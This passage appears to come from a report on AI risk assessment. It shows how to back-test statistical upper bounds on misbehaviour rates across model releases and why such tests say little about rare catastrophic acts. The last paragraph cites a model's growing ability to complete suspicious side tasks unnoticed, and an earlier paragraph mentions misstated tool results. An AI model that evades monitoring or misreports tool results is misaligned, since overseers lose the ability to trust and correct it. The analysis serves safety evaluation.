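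| a0 | Upper bound before release, per 100,000 | Was the later rate below it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | No |
| 1 | 1.1 | No |

Any weight up to about 0.24 would have given a bound above the later rate. When a release improves on its predecessor, almost any weight passes this test, so the informative cases are those where behaviour got worse. A weight of 0, which ignores the older version, will nearly always pass, so the developer should also report how far each bound was above the later rate. In this example, a weight of 0.1 is better than 0 because its bound still holds and is less than half as high.

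A few releases can show that a weight is too high, but not that it is right. Four versions give three changes. If the bound held for all three, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails up to 63% of the time. To show with the same confidence that a bound fails no more than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 releases without a miss.

Testing many behaviours at each release gives the back-test more cases, although they are not independent. If an assessor had used three times GPT-5.2's rate as the upper bound for GPT-5.4, the bound would have failed in 3 of 20 categories. This is only weak evidence against the method, because a sound 95% bound would fail in three or more of 20 independent categories about 8% of the time, and more often if the categories are correlated. The developer should keep the latest release out of the data used to choose the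 weight. Otherwise the back-test will only show that the weight fits the data it was chosen from.

None of this helps much with rare catastrophic acts. Suppose a model's true rate is 1 in 10 million tasks and the pooled bound is ten times too low. If the developer checks the bound against five past releases with the same true rate and a million tasks each, there is a 61% chance that no event occurs in any of them and the faulty bound passes every time. The developer could check common behaviours instead, such as misstated tool results or unwanted confirmations, but that only tests whether the weight suits those behaviours. The rate of a catastrophic act may change differently between versions.

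An older model may have a clean record only because it was incapable of the act. In 2025, Anthropic's case for Opus 4 rested partly on the model's unreliability at long, complex tasks. In a later passage quoted by METR, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "significantly stronger than prior models" at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Back-tests on versions that lacked an ability give no information about the first version that has it. The releases available for back-testing are also a favourable sample, since a developer whose model had caused a catastrophe would probably not have released several more.
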